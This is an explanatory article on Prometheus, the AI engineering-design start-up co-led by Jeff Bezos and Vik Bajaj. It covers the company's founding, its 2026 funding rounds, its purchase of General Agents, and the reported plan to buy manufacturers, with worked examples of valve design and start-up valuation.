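# Project Prometheus: Jeff Bezos's AI engineering company and its $10 billion funding round

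## What Prometheus is, and how products are designed and start-ups funded

Prometheus is an American artificial intelligence company that builds software for engineers who design and manufacture physical products, from computer chips to jet engines. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Vik Bajaj, a scientist who used to work at Google, are its co-chief executives. The company is based in San Francisco and has teams in London and Zurich, according to GeekWire (2026). It was called Project Prometheus until mid-2026.

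In April 2026, Reuters' *Jeff Bezos’ AI lab nears $38 billion valuation in funding deal* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Prometheus was close to raising $10 billion at a valuation of $38 billion. In June the company announced that it had raised $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion. It is a small company for such sums. Bezos gave the headcount as about 150 in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), an interview broadcast on June 11. By November it was about 250, according to 宇航猿 (2026) in the Chinese report *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*. According to the report, the company's home page showed little except a logo. Prometheus had not yet opened its tools to the public.

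Bezos calls the goal an "artificial general engineer". In the June interview, Bajaj described it as a set of tools that engineers would use throughout the process from design to manufacturing. In May, Bezos told CNBC (2026) that Prometheus was building something like a very modern version of computer-aided design (CAD) software, though he said he was oversimplifying. Engineers already use CAD software to draw their parts, and it stores the exact shape of every component.

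### The two founders

Bezos studied electrical engineering and computer science at Princeton, worked in finance, and founded Amazon in 1994 as an online bookshop. He was its chief executive until July 2021 and is now its executive chairman. In 2000 he also founded Blue Origin, which builds rockets. Press accounts usually call Prometheus his first chief executive job since Amazon. Blue Origin doesn't count because his title there has stayed "founder" and someone else, currently Dave Limp, is chief executive, according to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos Unveils AI Startup Project Prometheus* (2025). Bezos told CNBC in June that Prometheus takes up the bulk of his time. In May he said that he pays for both Blue Origin and Prometheus by selling Amazon shares, so he can finance a good part of the start-up he helps run. Prometheus has no corporate ties to either of his other companies, according to Axios'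 *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, although Bezos described Blue Origin there as a "case study" for the kind of customer he wants.

Bajaj is a physical chemist with a doctorate from MIT, who did research at Berkeley before moving to Google. In 2013 he co-founded the life sciences group inside Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. The group became the health company Verily in 2015, and Bajaj was its chief scientific officer. He left in 2016 for the same post at Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer, and a year later joined the investment firm Foresite Capital. From 2018 until February 2026 he led Foresite Labs, which sets up new biotechnology companies. Nearly all of this work was in medicine and biology rather than heavy industry, but it repeatedly involved turning laboratory science into companies. He and Bezos say they have not split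 the job and both take part in essentially every decision.

### What "physical AI" means

News stories tend to classify Prometheus as "physical AI". PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Jeff Bezos most egy feltaláló AI-ra tett fel 12 milliárd dollárt* explains that the term means applying the methods behind large language models and other generative AI to robotics, manufacturing and engineering design instead of to text, pictures or video.

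That definition puts two different kinds of product under one label. A robot has to sense its surroundings and move through them in real time, and a mistake can break something. A design tool is software that produces a shape or predicts how one will behave, and an engineer can inspect the result before anything is made. Progress with one does not automatically carry over to the other, so the label is a poor guide to what a company is good at. Fortune (2025) used the label for Prometheus at its launch, but noted that several well-funded start-ups were already in the category and that nobody outside the company could yet tell what it would add.

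Prometheus makes design tools, though some people have mistaken it for a robotics company. When CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin suggested to Bezos in May that Prometheus was really about AI robotics, Bezos replied that "we have nothing to do with robotics." In June he said he was speaking in public partly because people wrongly thought the company was making robots or "world models", which are neural networks that predict how a scene will change from one moment to the next. Bezos acknowledged to Axios that a customer could use Prometheus's software to design a robot, or a factory full of them.

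### From requirements to a finished valve

Bezos says the company's system can design valves, among other things, 宇航猿 reported. The usual process for designing a valve that shuts off the fuel to an aircraft engine shows what such a tool would speed up.

The work begins with requirements. The engine maker might want a valve that passes two litres of fuel a second with little loss of pressure, closes within half a second, works anywhere from −55 °C to 120 °C, weighs less than a kilogram and still seals after 50,000 openings. These numbers are invented, and a real specification would have many more. Some requirements conflict. A wider passage loses less pressure, but it needs a larger disc to block it, which is heavier and harder to shut quickly.

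An engineer then draws the valve in CAD: the housing, the disc, the seat that the disc presses against, the seal, the spring and the motor. The model records each dimension and how far a finished part may differ from it. Everyone who works on the valve afterwards, including the machinists, uses this file. Bajaj told CNBC that the CAD system is the "system of record" for products such as aeroplanes and jet engines, and that he does not expect Prometheus to eliminate it.

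The next step is simulation. A program called a solver divides the space inside the valve into small cells, often millions of them, and computes the fuel's pressure and speed in each cell by solving the equations of fluid flow numerically. Other solvers compute the stress in the housing and how heat spreads through it. These effects interact. Hot fuel makes the metal expand, which changes the gap at the seat and therefore how much fuel leaks. Engineers call a simulation that handles several such effects together multiphysics. A detailed run can take hours or days, which is why there is interest in neural surrogates, networks that predict a solver's answer much faster but with some error.

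Even a very good solver depends on the engineer's assumptions about friction, wear and surface roughness, so the team builds a prototype. A machine shop can cut a housing from solid metal fairly quickly. If the final product will have a cast housing, someone must first design and make the mould, which can take months.

Technicians put the prototype on a test rig, where they pump fuel through it, chill it, heat it, shake it and raise the pressure well above the normal working level. Some of these tests cannot be sped up. Opening the prototype 50,000 times, once every ten seconds, takes nearly six days of continuous running. If the seal fails on the fifth day, the team replaces it and starts the count again.

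Certification is a regulator's formal approval that a product is safe to use. In aviation, the regulator generally approves the whole engine or aircraft, and the valve's maker supplies test records for the valve. Approval applies to one particular design, so if the team later moves a passage or changes an alloy, it has to show that the old evidence still applies or test again.

Production is a separate problem. A skilled machinist can make one valve that seals, but that does not prove that a factory can make a thousand a month that all seal. The manufacturer has to find suppliers, design the inspection, keep rejects down and choose manufacturing processes. Bezos told CNBC that there are thousands of these processes, including hundreds of kinds of welding.

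### Where the loop repeats

In practice engineers keep returning to earlier steps, and fixing one fault can reopen almost every decision in the design. Suppose the cold test shows a leak because the seal shrinks at −55 °C. A stiffer spring would press the disc harder against its seat, but the motor would have to be larger to overcome it, which would put the valve over its weight limit. To save weight the engineer could thin the housing, but that would require a new stress calculation, a new prototype and another rig test.

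Going back to an earlier step takes more work the further along the team is. Going back from simulation to the CAD model may take a day or two. Going back from the test rig takes weeks or months because new metal parts have to be made, and a fault found in production can require new moulds and new evidence for the regulator. Engineers therefore try to find mistakes while the valve exists only as a computer model.

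Suppose, again with invented figures, that the valve needs twenty rounds of simulation at two days each and four rounds of prototype and test at ten weeks each, one after another. Simulation then takes 40 days, and building and testing take 280. A tool that made every simulation instantaneous would save only an eighth of the total time. A tool that predicted results well enough for the team to skip two of the four prototypes would save 140 days, close to half. Accuracy is therefore worth much more than speed, provided the engineers and eventually the regulator are willing to rely on the predictions.

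Prometheus's founders are seeking the second kind of saving. Bezos said in June that building faster requires simulating all the physics on a computer, down to the manufacturing processes, which he called very difficult but possible. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, reported that both founders repeatedly brought up the productivity gained by automating the long process of refining prototypes.

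Bigger products are harder to design because each part's requirements depend on the parts around it. A jet engine has thousands of parts, and Bajaj says it takes many thousands of people about a decade to develop. Proving that the design works usually involves years of prototypes. Bezos told Axios that a customer who asks for the same engine with 10% more thrust might be asking for a ten-year programme. More thrust requires moving more air or burning hotter, and either one changes the loads on blades, bearings and cooling passages that were adequate before.

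### How a private company raises money

This kind of software costs a lot before it earns anything. Bezos called Prometheus a "capital-intensive start-up" and said its large expenses are computing power and creating training data. A company that is not listed on a stock exchange usually raises such money in a funding round, by selling shares directly to a small number of investors. The first large round is called the Series A, and the next the Series B.

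For example, a start-up has 8 million shares, all held by its founders and staff. The founders and investors agree that the company is worth $80 million before the investment, or $10 a share. This is called the pre-money valuation. The company then creates 2 million new shares and sells them to the investors for $20 million. There are now 10 million shares at $10 each, so the post-money valuation is $100 million and the investors own a fifth of the company. The founders and staff have sold no shares, but their 8 million shares now make up four fifths of the company.

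Headlines often leave out whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, and the difference matters. If $100 million had been the pre-money figure, the same $20 million would have bought only a sixth of the company. Daily Tribune's *Bezos bets billions on engineering's next revolution* (2026) put Prometheus's valuation at $29 billion in the same week that Axios put it at $41 billion. The difference is exactly the $12 billion of the June round, so these are very probably the pre-money and post-money values of one deal, though neither outlet labels its number.

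In the example, the company receives $20 million. Nobody has paid the other $80 million of its valuation, which comes from applying the price of the newest shares to all the old ones. That is a generous way to count, because investors' shares usually carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as getting their money back first if someone buys the company for a disappointing price. The share price also reflects what a few buyers agreed to on one occasion, and it can be lower in the next round.

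Usually one investor, the lead, examines the business, negotiates that price and the other terms with the founders, and puts in a large share of the money, often in return for a seat on the board. The other investors then join on broadly the same terms. A well-known lead reassures them because it has presumably examined the company more closely than they have.

The money need not arrive all at once, either. Investors first agree on outline terms, most of which are not binding, then sign contracts, and pay when the deal closes. A large round may close in stages, and some contracts release part of the money only when the company reaches a target. The start-up in the example could truthfully announce a $20 million round after receiving only $12 million. A report that a company "has raised" a sum may therefore refer to money committed or money paid in. Reuters reported in April that investors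 were expected to close Prometheus's $10 billion deal soon, but that the parties had not yet finalised it.

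## Founding and launch, 2024 to early 2026

Prometheus began in 2024 inside Foresite Labs, which Bajaj was running. Foresite Labs says on its website that it incubated the company that year with Arch, a venture capital firm that also invested in the June 2026 round. An incubator of this kind lends a new company scientists, engineers and managers until the company can hire its own, and gives it access to shared data and software.

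The company apparently started under a placeholder name, which 宇航猿 reported as FL2024-008 INC. No company or securities filing has surfaced to confirm this, so the name rests on one article published two years later. JobGrid's recruitment page *foresite-labs-fl2024-006* lists seven vacancies at a maker of diagnostic instruments, and both labels fit a pattern of the lab's initials, the year and a serial number. That makes FL2024-008 a plausible name for a Foresite Labs company, but it doesn't prove that the company was Prometheus.

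The name "Project Prometheus" also dates from well before the public launch. In late 2024 Bajaj had dinner near Los Angeles with two AI researchers, and he later discussed with them an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus". They eventually declined to lead the company. Reuters reporters saw a copy of the letter, according to their story in AsiaOne, *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). It outlined more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" through the Series B, from investors including Bezos. The Series A alone came to about three times that, so the plan must have grown considerably after Bajaj wrote the letter.

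Bezos's own role grew too. According to 宇航猿, he put in seed money, the small first investment before a Series A, in late 2024. At a conference in November 2026, he said the work had moved so fast that he could not stay on the sidelines. The letter fits this account, since Bajaj was then offering to make one of the researchers the public face of the company.

### The New York Times story

The New York Times revealed Prometheus to the public on 17 November 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*, the newspaper cited three people familiar with the company, who said that it had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from Bezos, and that he would run it jointly with Bajaj. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion and himself as co-CEO* that so much funding would make it one of the best-financed early-stage start-ups in the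 world.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Bajaj's LinkedIn profile named him as co-founder and co-chief executive. The company had a LinkedIn page with the tagline "AI for the physical economy" but no website, according to Briefly's *Jeff Bezos calls his AI company 'Project Prometheus'*, a digest of a Fast Company article. Lichtenberg could not establish when the company was founded or where it would be based. Information about the funding, Bezos's job and the product came from unnamed people, and the founders said little in public for the next six months.

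Reports in 2026 supported the claims about money and leadership. Bezos and Bajaj were listed as co-chief executives. In June, Axios described a $6.2 billion Series A with Bezos as the largest backer, although that figure is hard to reconcile with the totals given later.

Early reports about the product were less reliable. The Times reported that Prometheus would apply AI to engineering and manufacturing in computing, aerospace and cars, which is close to what the founders have said since. It added that this "dovetails with Mr. Bezos' interest in taking people to outer space", a line that Semafor's *Jeff Bezos launching AI startup* (2025) repeated. Lichtenberg went further and expected the company to work closely with Blue Origin, but the two turned out to have no corporate tie.

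The Times also indicated that the company would train its models using a method similar to that of Periodic Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025). Periodic Labs, a start-up, had recently raised $300 million to build a laboratory in which robots carry out experiments. The robots might mix and heat a material, for instance, while instruments record what happens, and the company then trains its model on the results. The model learns from physical trial and error, including the failures, which researchers seldom write up, so a model trained on published text would mostly miss them.

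Learning from robot experiments would be a sensible response to the lack of a large public store of manufacturing data. But in November 2026 Bajaj described a somewhat different method, saying that Prometheus produces training data with its own physics simulations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone has to check a simulation against measurements. The plan may also have changed, or the Times's sources may have known only part of it. Nobody at the company had confirmed in 2025 that it would learn from robot experiments.

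The comparison with a robot laboratory probably helped spread the idea that Prometheus was a robotics company. Built In's *Inside Project Prometheus*, for example, said the technology would give autonomous industrial robots a more practical understanding of how things work. Bezos did not publicly correct this impression until May 2026.

### First reactions and another claim to the name

Elon Musk responded to the news by calling Bezos a "copycat" on X, IBTimes UK's *Battle of AI Titans* reported. Molla compared the two men's companies in *Elon Musk runs an AI startup*. Musk leads Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI start-up xAI, and has been working xAI's technology into his cars and spacecraft. Bezos had Amazon and Blue Origin, and now an AI start-up intended to help make cars and spacecraft. Their holdings look similar, but the AI products are less so, since xAI is best known for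 a chatbot and Prometheus is making tools for engineers.

Semafor noted that Bezos was entering a crowded field, with a growing number of start-ups raising billions of dollars to apply AI to the physical sciences.

Other coverage cited remarks Bezos had made at a technology conference in Turin the month before the launch. "There is an AI bubble," he said, according to Lichtenberg. He called it an industrial bubble rather than a financial one, and compared it to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, when many companies failed but some produced life-saving medicines. In such a period "everything gets funded", he said, and investors struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones. He thought this was probably happening in AI, but still expected the benefits to society to be "gigantic".

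Bezos's audience did not know that he had been backing an AI start-up for about a year. Backing it was consistent with his view of industrial bubbles. If he is right, society can gain a lot from a boom in which most investors lose money. But that argument is about the whole field, and it gives no reason to think that Prometheus in particular is one of the good ideas. By his own account, raising $6.2 billion in such a market would be weak evidence that it is. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, which invested in Prometheus the following June, told the same conference that a lot of the capital going into AI would not deliver returns.

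On the day the Times story appeared, a California lawyer named Patrick Wallen applied to register "Project Prometheus" as a trademark. According to Briefly's digest, the application listed a home address and a website for software that uses AI to assess people's performance for hiring and development. Wallen told Fast Company that he was building a platform for scoring lawyers, that he had made an early version in the design program Figma, and that an incubator had recently accepted him. Fast Company found no records of the business, only a company of the same name that someone else had registered in California several years earlier.

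This had not become a legal fight by December 2025, when Wallen said he had not heard from Bezos's company. In the United States, rights to a name depend largely on who first used it in trade and whether customers would confuse the two products, so filing first does not settle the matter. Software for rating lawyers and software for designing engines have few customers in common. Prometheus had dropped "Project" from its name by June 2026, but Axios gave no reason for the change, and nothing published connects it with Wallen.

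### The purchase of General Agents

Nine days after the Times story, Wired reported that Prometheus had bought a small start-up called General Agents. Wired cited corporate filings, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents*. The price is not public. SiliconANGLE noted that the deal reportedly closed in June 2025, shortly after one of the start-up's founders attended an AI event that Bajaj hosted. Some later accounts, including 宇航猿's, date the purchase to November, when the news came out.

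Sherjil Ozair, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and William Guss, previously of OpenAI, founded General Agents in 2024. In April 2025 they released Ace, an AI agent that operated a computer by mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Ace's neural network took in a user's typed request and an image of the screen, and produced a mouse click or keystrokes. It then used an image of the updated screen to choose the next action. Demonstrations on the company's website showed Ace editing videos, copying data between programs and booking a place to stay. The company claimed that Ace did some tasks better than Operator, a similar agent from OpenAI.

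Ozair described the training in the Hacker News thread *Ace*. Staff recorded their screens and all their mouse and keyboard input as they worked. The company used the recordings to pair what was on the screen with the person's next action. It then trained the network to reproduce that action, a method called behaviour cloning. According to General Agents' website, the training covered more than a million tasks. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the recordings mostly show people doing things correctly. After one wrong click, the network may face a screen unlike any in its training data, and errors can pile up from there.

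Prometheus's reasons for the purchase were unclear at the time. SiliconANGLE guessed that the purpose was industrial robots. A job advertisement suggested that Ace's models belonged to a family that turns images and written instructions into actions, and researchers mainly use such models to control robots. But Ace's actions were clicks and keystrokes, so the purchase was not strong evidence of a plan to build robots.

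A more natural explanation, given what the founders have said since, is that engineers do much of their work in complicated desktop programs. 宇航猿 reported that setting up a single physics simulation by hand can take days or weeks. An agent that could operate CAD software and solvers would save some of that time. When a questioner in the thread asked whether Ace could learn programs it had never seen, such as a finance firm's in-house software, Ozair said it could. General Agents' own training staff made the recordings, and Ozair said the company could quite easily build custom agents for businesses this way. Prometheus has not said whether its tools use any part of Ace. It may have wanted the people most of all. Both General Agents founders joined, along with a handful of their colleagues.

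### Hiring

PYMNTS reported that Prometheus had nearly 100 employees when the Times story appeared, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SiliconANGLE reported more than 100 on 26 November. After the General Agents deal became public, Built In reported roughly 120 and added Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia to the list of former employers.

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had hired "hundreds" of people across San Francisco, London and Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*. That estimate was probably too high, since the founders gave a figure of about 150 two months later.

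The best-known recruit of that period was Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of xAI who led the infrastructure work on Colossus, its supercomputer. He returned to OpenAI, a former employer, in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Bezos poaches xAI cofounder from OpenAI for his Project Prometheus startup*, and moved to Prometheus in early 2026 to work on infrastructure there. In AI, infrastructure means the computers, their networks and power supplies, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job when some fail. Many of the company's other recruits also specialised in infrastructure, according to *Jeff Bezos Is Quietly Building an A.I. Dream Team at Project Prometheus*.

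Besides the AI researchers and infrastructure specialists that any well-funded AI laboratory would hire, Prometheus needed people who had designed physical things. 宇航猿 reported that by November 2026 its staff included engineers from aerospace, chemistry, materials, energy and shipbuilding or other marine work. Some had come from Red Bull's Formula 1 technology group and the self-driving car company Waymo, and one had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter. The chief scientist for the US Army's ground vehicles was among the company's advisers. Salaries for such a team are small next to $6.2 billion, and 宇航猿 reported that Prometheus had already committed a large part of its funding to buying computing power.

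## The plan to buy industrial companies

The founders wanted money for acquisitions as well as computing power. On 26 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were seeking tens of billions of dollars to buy industrial businesses disrupted by AI. They would use AI to improve those businesses' profit margins, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*.

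A holding company, which exists mainly to own other companies, would make the purchases. Samaa TV described it as separate from Prometheus and gave jet engines and semiconductors as examples of the industries it would buy into. The founders' talks with investors involved the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which invests the emirate's surplus wealth, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. It is unclear from published summaries of the story whether those talks were about the holding company, shares in Prometheus itself, or both.

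The idea of buying companies that AI has hurt drew some hostile comment. Wilkins, in *Jeff Bezos Gathering Money to Buy Companies Gutted by AI*, called the tactic "break it, then buy it" and compared Bezos to the banker J. P. Morgan, who bought up struggling industrial firms from the 1890s and brought two thirds of American steel production under one company. But Prometheus had no product on the market in February 2026, so it had not yet damaged any companies. The comparison with Morgan is also loose, because the reported targets are spread over several industries, which would give a buyer much less power over prices than Morgan had in steel. A simpler reading is that the founders expect manufacturers to be worth more once they adopt good AI tools, and want to own some of them before that happens.

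The reported figure was much larger three weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal wrote on 19 March that Bezos was in "early talks" to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Seeking $100 Billion to Buy Manufacturing Companies*. He had met representatives of sovereign wealth funds in the Middle East a few months earlier and had since been to Singapore. Investor documents called the fund a "manufacturing transformation vehicle". SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos is planning to raise $100 billion* (2026) listed chipmaking, defence and aerospace among its target industries. Bezos's spokesperson did not immediately reply to questions, according to Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026).

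The two newspapers were probably describing the same plan. Both gave the amount Bezos hoped to raise, and neither reported that any investor had committed money. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) doubted the larger figure. Only SoftBank's Vision Fund had raised close to $100 billion privately, and it depended heavily on Middle Eastern states that might now be more careful with their money.

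### Two separate sums

The $100 billion fund would pay the shareholders of existing manufacturers and is separate from the capital Prometheus raises for its own work. Prometheus was raising another $6 billion for itself at the same time, according to the Wall Street Journal story as summarised in Newcomer's *Big Guns Including Bezos & Blackstone Join the AI Transformation Fray*. Some outlets treated the two as one fundraising effort. Manufacturing Digital's *How Jeff Bezos is Raising US$100bn for AI Manufacturing*, for instance, described Bezos as raising the $100 billion "under the name Project Prometheus". JPMorgan later invested in Prometheus, but that does not show that it has invested in the holding company.

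The legal relationship between the fund and Prometheus is still unknown. In March, Axios could not establish whether the fund would be part of Prometheus, or whether Prometheus would just sell its tools to the companies the fund bought, perhaps exclusively. A month later, The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical* called the fund a parallel holding company with its own fundraising. If that is right, Prometheus shareholders would not automatically own any part of the manufacturers.

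### How owning a manufacturer would help

Suppose the holding company buys the maker of the aircraft fuel valve described earlier. The valve company has years of machine settings, casting scans, and test results, including those for seals that failed. Very little of this kind of information is on the internet. Prometheus uses it to train its tools and to check their predictions against what happened. The valve company's engineers then design the next valve with these tools, and if the tools are good, they build fewer prototypes and scrap fewer castings. That raises profit, and the holding company keeps the increase because it owns the business. The next manufacturer it buys starts with better tools than the first one had.

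In June, Axios described an exchange in which the companies would give Prometheus their data and, it presumed, get tools in return. The Wall Street Journal reported that Bezos planned to use Prometheus's technology to make the fund's businesses more efficient and profitable, and that some investment firms were already trying a similar approach in accounting and property management.

An owner can also order changes that a software supplier can only suggest, such as installing sensors. Many traditional factories lack even basic digital monitoring, 宇航猿 reported, so they may have no records to hand over when the deal closes. An owner can also require staff to use the tools. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, points out that industrial AI is not a "drop-in product" and has to become part of existing engineering work, production systems and safety cases (the documented arguments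 that a product is safe).

Axios compared the plan to a private equity "rollup", in which an investor develops a new way of running businesses in an industry, buys many of them and applies it to each. Reporters have also often compared it to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, which has a similar legal structure. The rollup is the closer comparison because this plan depends on changing how the companies work, while Buffett was known for buying well-run companies and leaving their managers alone.

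### A licence or the whole company

An example with invented figures shows the financial case for ownership. The valve company makes a profit of $50 million a year, and the stock market values it at ten times that, $500 million. The holding company has to offer $600 million to persuade the shareholders to sell. Prometheus's tools then add $20 million a year to the profit.

Over five years that is $100 million of extra profit. If the market still values the company at ten times its annual profit, the company is also worth $200 million more at the end, which brings the total gain from the tools to $300 million. The holding company paid the old shareholders an extra $100 million, so it is $200 million better off than if it had bought at the market price and changed nothing.

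If Prometheus had sold the valve company a licence instead, it could not have charged the full $20 million a year, because the customer would have had no reason to buy. If it charged a fifth of the benefit, $4 million a year, the licence would be worth $60 million, using the same valuation of five years of payments plus ten times the annual payment.

A third possibility is to sell the licence and buy a 20% stake at the market price. The table shows all three, and what happens if the tools add only $5 million a year. The figures exclude taxes, interest and the cost of developing the software, and combine Prometheus and the holding company into one investor.

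| Arrangement | Money spent on shares | Gain if the tools add $20 million a year | Gain if they add $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence only | None | $60 million | $15 million |
| Licence and a 20% stake | $100 million | $108 million | $27 million |
| Whole company | $600 million | $200 million | Loss of $25 million |

Buying the whole company earns the most from any one manufacturer, but it ties up far more money and is the only arrangement in this example that can lose money. Four licences would earn more than the one purchase and require no spending on shares. For $600 million, the investor could instead buy 20% stakes in six manufacturers and gain $648 million if the tools work well.

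On these figures, buying manufacturers looks like a poor use of money. The case for it has to be that manufacturers gain more from the tools under an owner than under a licence. If a licensee's engineers use the tools half-heartedly and gain $5 million a year, while an owner who can reorganise the design office gains $20 million, the fair comparison is between the extra $15 million a year and the $200 million. The data also has value, since records from one valve company might improve the tools for the others. Nobody outside Prometheus has the evidence to say how large either effect is.

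If the holding company and Prometheus have different shareholders, they also have to agree on a price for the tools. A lower price favours the holding company's investors at the expense of Prometheus's. Bezos would presumably have an interest in both companies.

### Why a customer might keep its data

A rival valve maker might reasonably refuse to license the tools. To get much use out of them, it would have to load in its designs and perhaps its test results, and the supplier's owners would also own its competitor.

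Amazon has faced a similar complaint, because it sells its own products in the same online shop as outside merchants. At a congressional hearing in 2020, Bezos said he could not guarantee that employees had never used individual merchants' sales data to develop Amazon's own products, although company policy forbade it (Axios, *Bezos*, 2020). In *Price Competition Under Information (Dis)Advantage*, Chen and Tsai (2023) studied daily data from an e-commerce platform whose owner also sells there. The owner and the outside merchants all used past sales to set their prices, but only the owner used competitors' sales data. Chen and Tsai estimated that ending the owner's access to that data would raise social welfare by 0.33%, and that giving merchants the same access would raise it by 1.65%.

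The second remedy would hardly work in engineering, since no valve maker wants its casting process shared with the whole industry. But engineering firms have more choice than many online merchants, because they can keep using the simulation software they already have. Prometheus is therefore more likely to lose some customers than those customers are to lose their secrets.

Bezos seems to accept that companies have reason to keep their data private. In November 2026 he advised those with truly unique data not to share it, 宇航猿 reported. Bajaj responded that Prometheus can use its simulated data to train its basic models without manufacturers' core proprietary processes. That should reassure customers, but it also weakens the argument for buying companies to get their data. The less Prometheus needs factory records, the more the plan depends on the authority and share of the profit that come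 with ownership.

Some manufacturers have already cooperated. Bezos told Hoffman in June that part of the company's data came from working with companies that were improving their processes, and Hoffman reported that the data included test results. The founders would not name the companies, and the terms are not public. Suppliers of business software often promise by contract not to train on a customer's files, or let the customer run the program on its own computers. Prometheus has not published terms offering either protection.

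### Slow deals and ordinary management

Buying a manufacturer usually takes longer than adding software customers, which can happen in weeks. The buyer has to examine the company's accounts, contracts and liabilities, agree on a price and often wait for regulators. Two of the reported target industries, defence and chipmaking, are among those where governments scrutinize foreign investment most closely, and much of the fund's money might come from foreign states. Their involvement need not block a deal, especially if they stay passive investors, but it can add months.

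The buyer then has to run the business, which means keeping the experienced engineers, delivering existing orders and persuading people to trust a new design tool. A good tool doesn't make any of this much easier. If the valve company loses its best casting specialist after the sale, the damage could easily outweigh the first year's gain from the software. Newcomer called the idea of transforming a company with AI from the top down "a theory rather than a proven opportunity", and said Bezos would have to show that it was more than ordinary private equity cost-cutting.

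The best precedents so far are in office work. Thrive Holdings funds start-ups that buy small service businesses, such as accounting firms, and rebuild them around AI, and the venture capital firm General Catalyst has backed similar efforts. Even good results there would be weak evidence that the approach would work for a jet engine maker, because an accounting firm already keeps most of its records on computers and can change how it works without machining parts or getting an aviation regulator to approve them.

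An AI company can also get an owner's authority more cheaply by working with investors who already own companies. According to Newcomer, in March 2026 OpenAI was discussing a $10 billion joint venture with investors including TPG and Bain Capital to sell AI to the companies they own, and Anthropic was discussing a similar arrangement with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The AI company gets customers whose owners want the tools used, and it doesn't have to pay for the factories, but it gives up the owner's share of the gain.

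### From buying companies to investing in them

Bezos first spoke publicly about the plan in the June interview with CNBC. David Faber asked him whether Prometheus would buy companies to benefit from its technology, and whether it would do so itself or through a separate vehicle. "We may buy parts of companies," Bezos replied, adding that they would then help those companies improve their manufacturing. He did not answer the question about a vehicle. When Faber suggested that this was a private equity approach, Bezos said he was not sure he would frame it that way. He said the plan was "still in work" and that it was premature to say more.

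That week the founders also declined to discuss the reported $100 billion with Axios or the portfolio of companies with Hoffman. Hoffman nevertheless reported that they had been raising funds either to buy industrial giants or to build competitors from scratch. A new competitor would not have to change an old company's habits, but it would start without the old company's records, certificates or customers.

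"Parts of companies" could mean whole divisions or minority stakes. A minority shareholder gets a portion of the profit but usually cannot order the company's engineers to change their methods or hand over their data.

By November Bezos was talking about investing in companies. At a Semafor conference on the 17th, he said that manufacturing was far too large a market for a walled garden and that Prometheus would have to work openly with thousands of outside companies, according to 宇航猿. Prometheus would also invest in some of the companies that used its tools and share in their growth. This is close to the middle row of the table. It reduces the conflict with customers, though a valve maker may still hesitate to send its designs to a part-owner of its rival. Asked about combining Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, Bezos called it "such a funny idea" but added "right now", which left the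 possibility open (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Such A Funny Idea*).

These remarks may mark a retreat from buying whole companies, but Bezos had never publicly confirmed the larger plan, and he did not rule it out in November. He may have been describing only what Prometheus would do with its own money, not what the separate fund would do.

As of early December 2026, neither Bezos nor Prometheus had announced a holding company, and no news report had named an investor that had committed money to one or a manufacturer that one had bought. Prometheus's only known acquisition, General Agents, was a software start-up. A private fund can collect its first commitments without announcing them, so there may be activity that hasn't been reported, but the $100 billion is so far a reported fundraising target.

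## The $10 billion round of April 2026

Prometheus's own fundraising moved faster than the plan to buy manufacturers. On 20 April 2026, Cristina Criddle and George Hammond, citing people familiar with the deal, reported in the Financial Times that the company was close to a $10 billion deal, with JPMorgan and BlackRock among the new investors, according to DELFINEO's *Jeff Bezos's AI lab Prometheus nears $38bn valuation* (2026). OODA Loop's *Jeff Bezos’s AI lab nears $38bn valuation in funding deal*, which appears to reproduce the opening of the story, gives a post-money valuation of $38 billion ("including the new money").

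According to *Project Prometheus Reportedly Closes $10 Billion Funding Round At $38 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 23 April that the round had closed without a lead investor and that Prometheus might publish the full list of investors in the coming months. The reported closing may have been only a first stage, since the company announced a larger sum seven weeks later.

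Nobody involved confirmed the reported round on the record at the time. Prometheus, BlackRock and JPMorgan declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to *Jeff Bezos nears US$10 bil funding for AI lab, FT says* (Anderson, 2026). BlackRock also declined to comment to Reuters, JPMorgan did not immediately respond, and Reuters could not reach Bezos, according to the Reuters story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, *Jeff Bezos AI lab nears US38 billion valuation in funding deal*. Reuters also sought comment from Sherjil Ozair and William Guss, whom it called the project's co-founders, although they had joined through the purchase of General Agents.

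A company spokesperson first confirmed in June that the two firms had invested, listing them among the backers of the $12 billion round (Hoskins, 2026, *Jeff Bezos’ AI start-up Prometheus valued at US$41 bil in funding round*). The reports of a $38 billion valuation and no lead investor still come only from unnamed sources, and no report says how much either firm invested.

Reports that week differed even on the number of employees. The Financial Times reported hundreds, and Anderson reported "dozens", based on LinkedIn profiles. The Next Web's *Jeff Bezos’ physical AI lab is close to raising $10 billion* gave the most plausible figure, more than 120.

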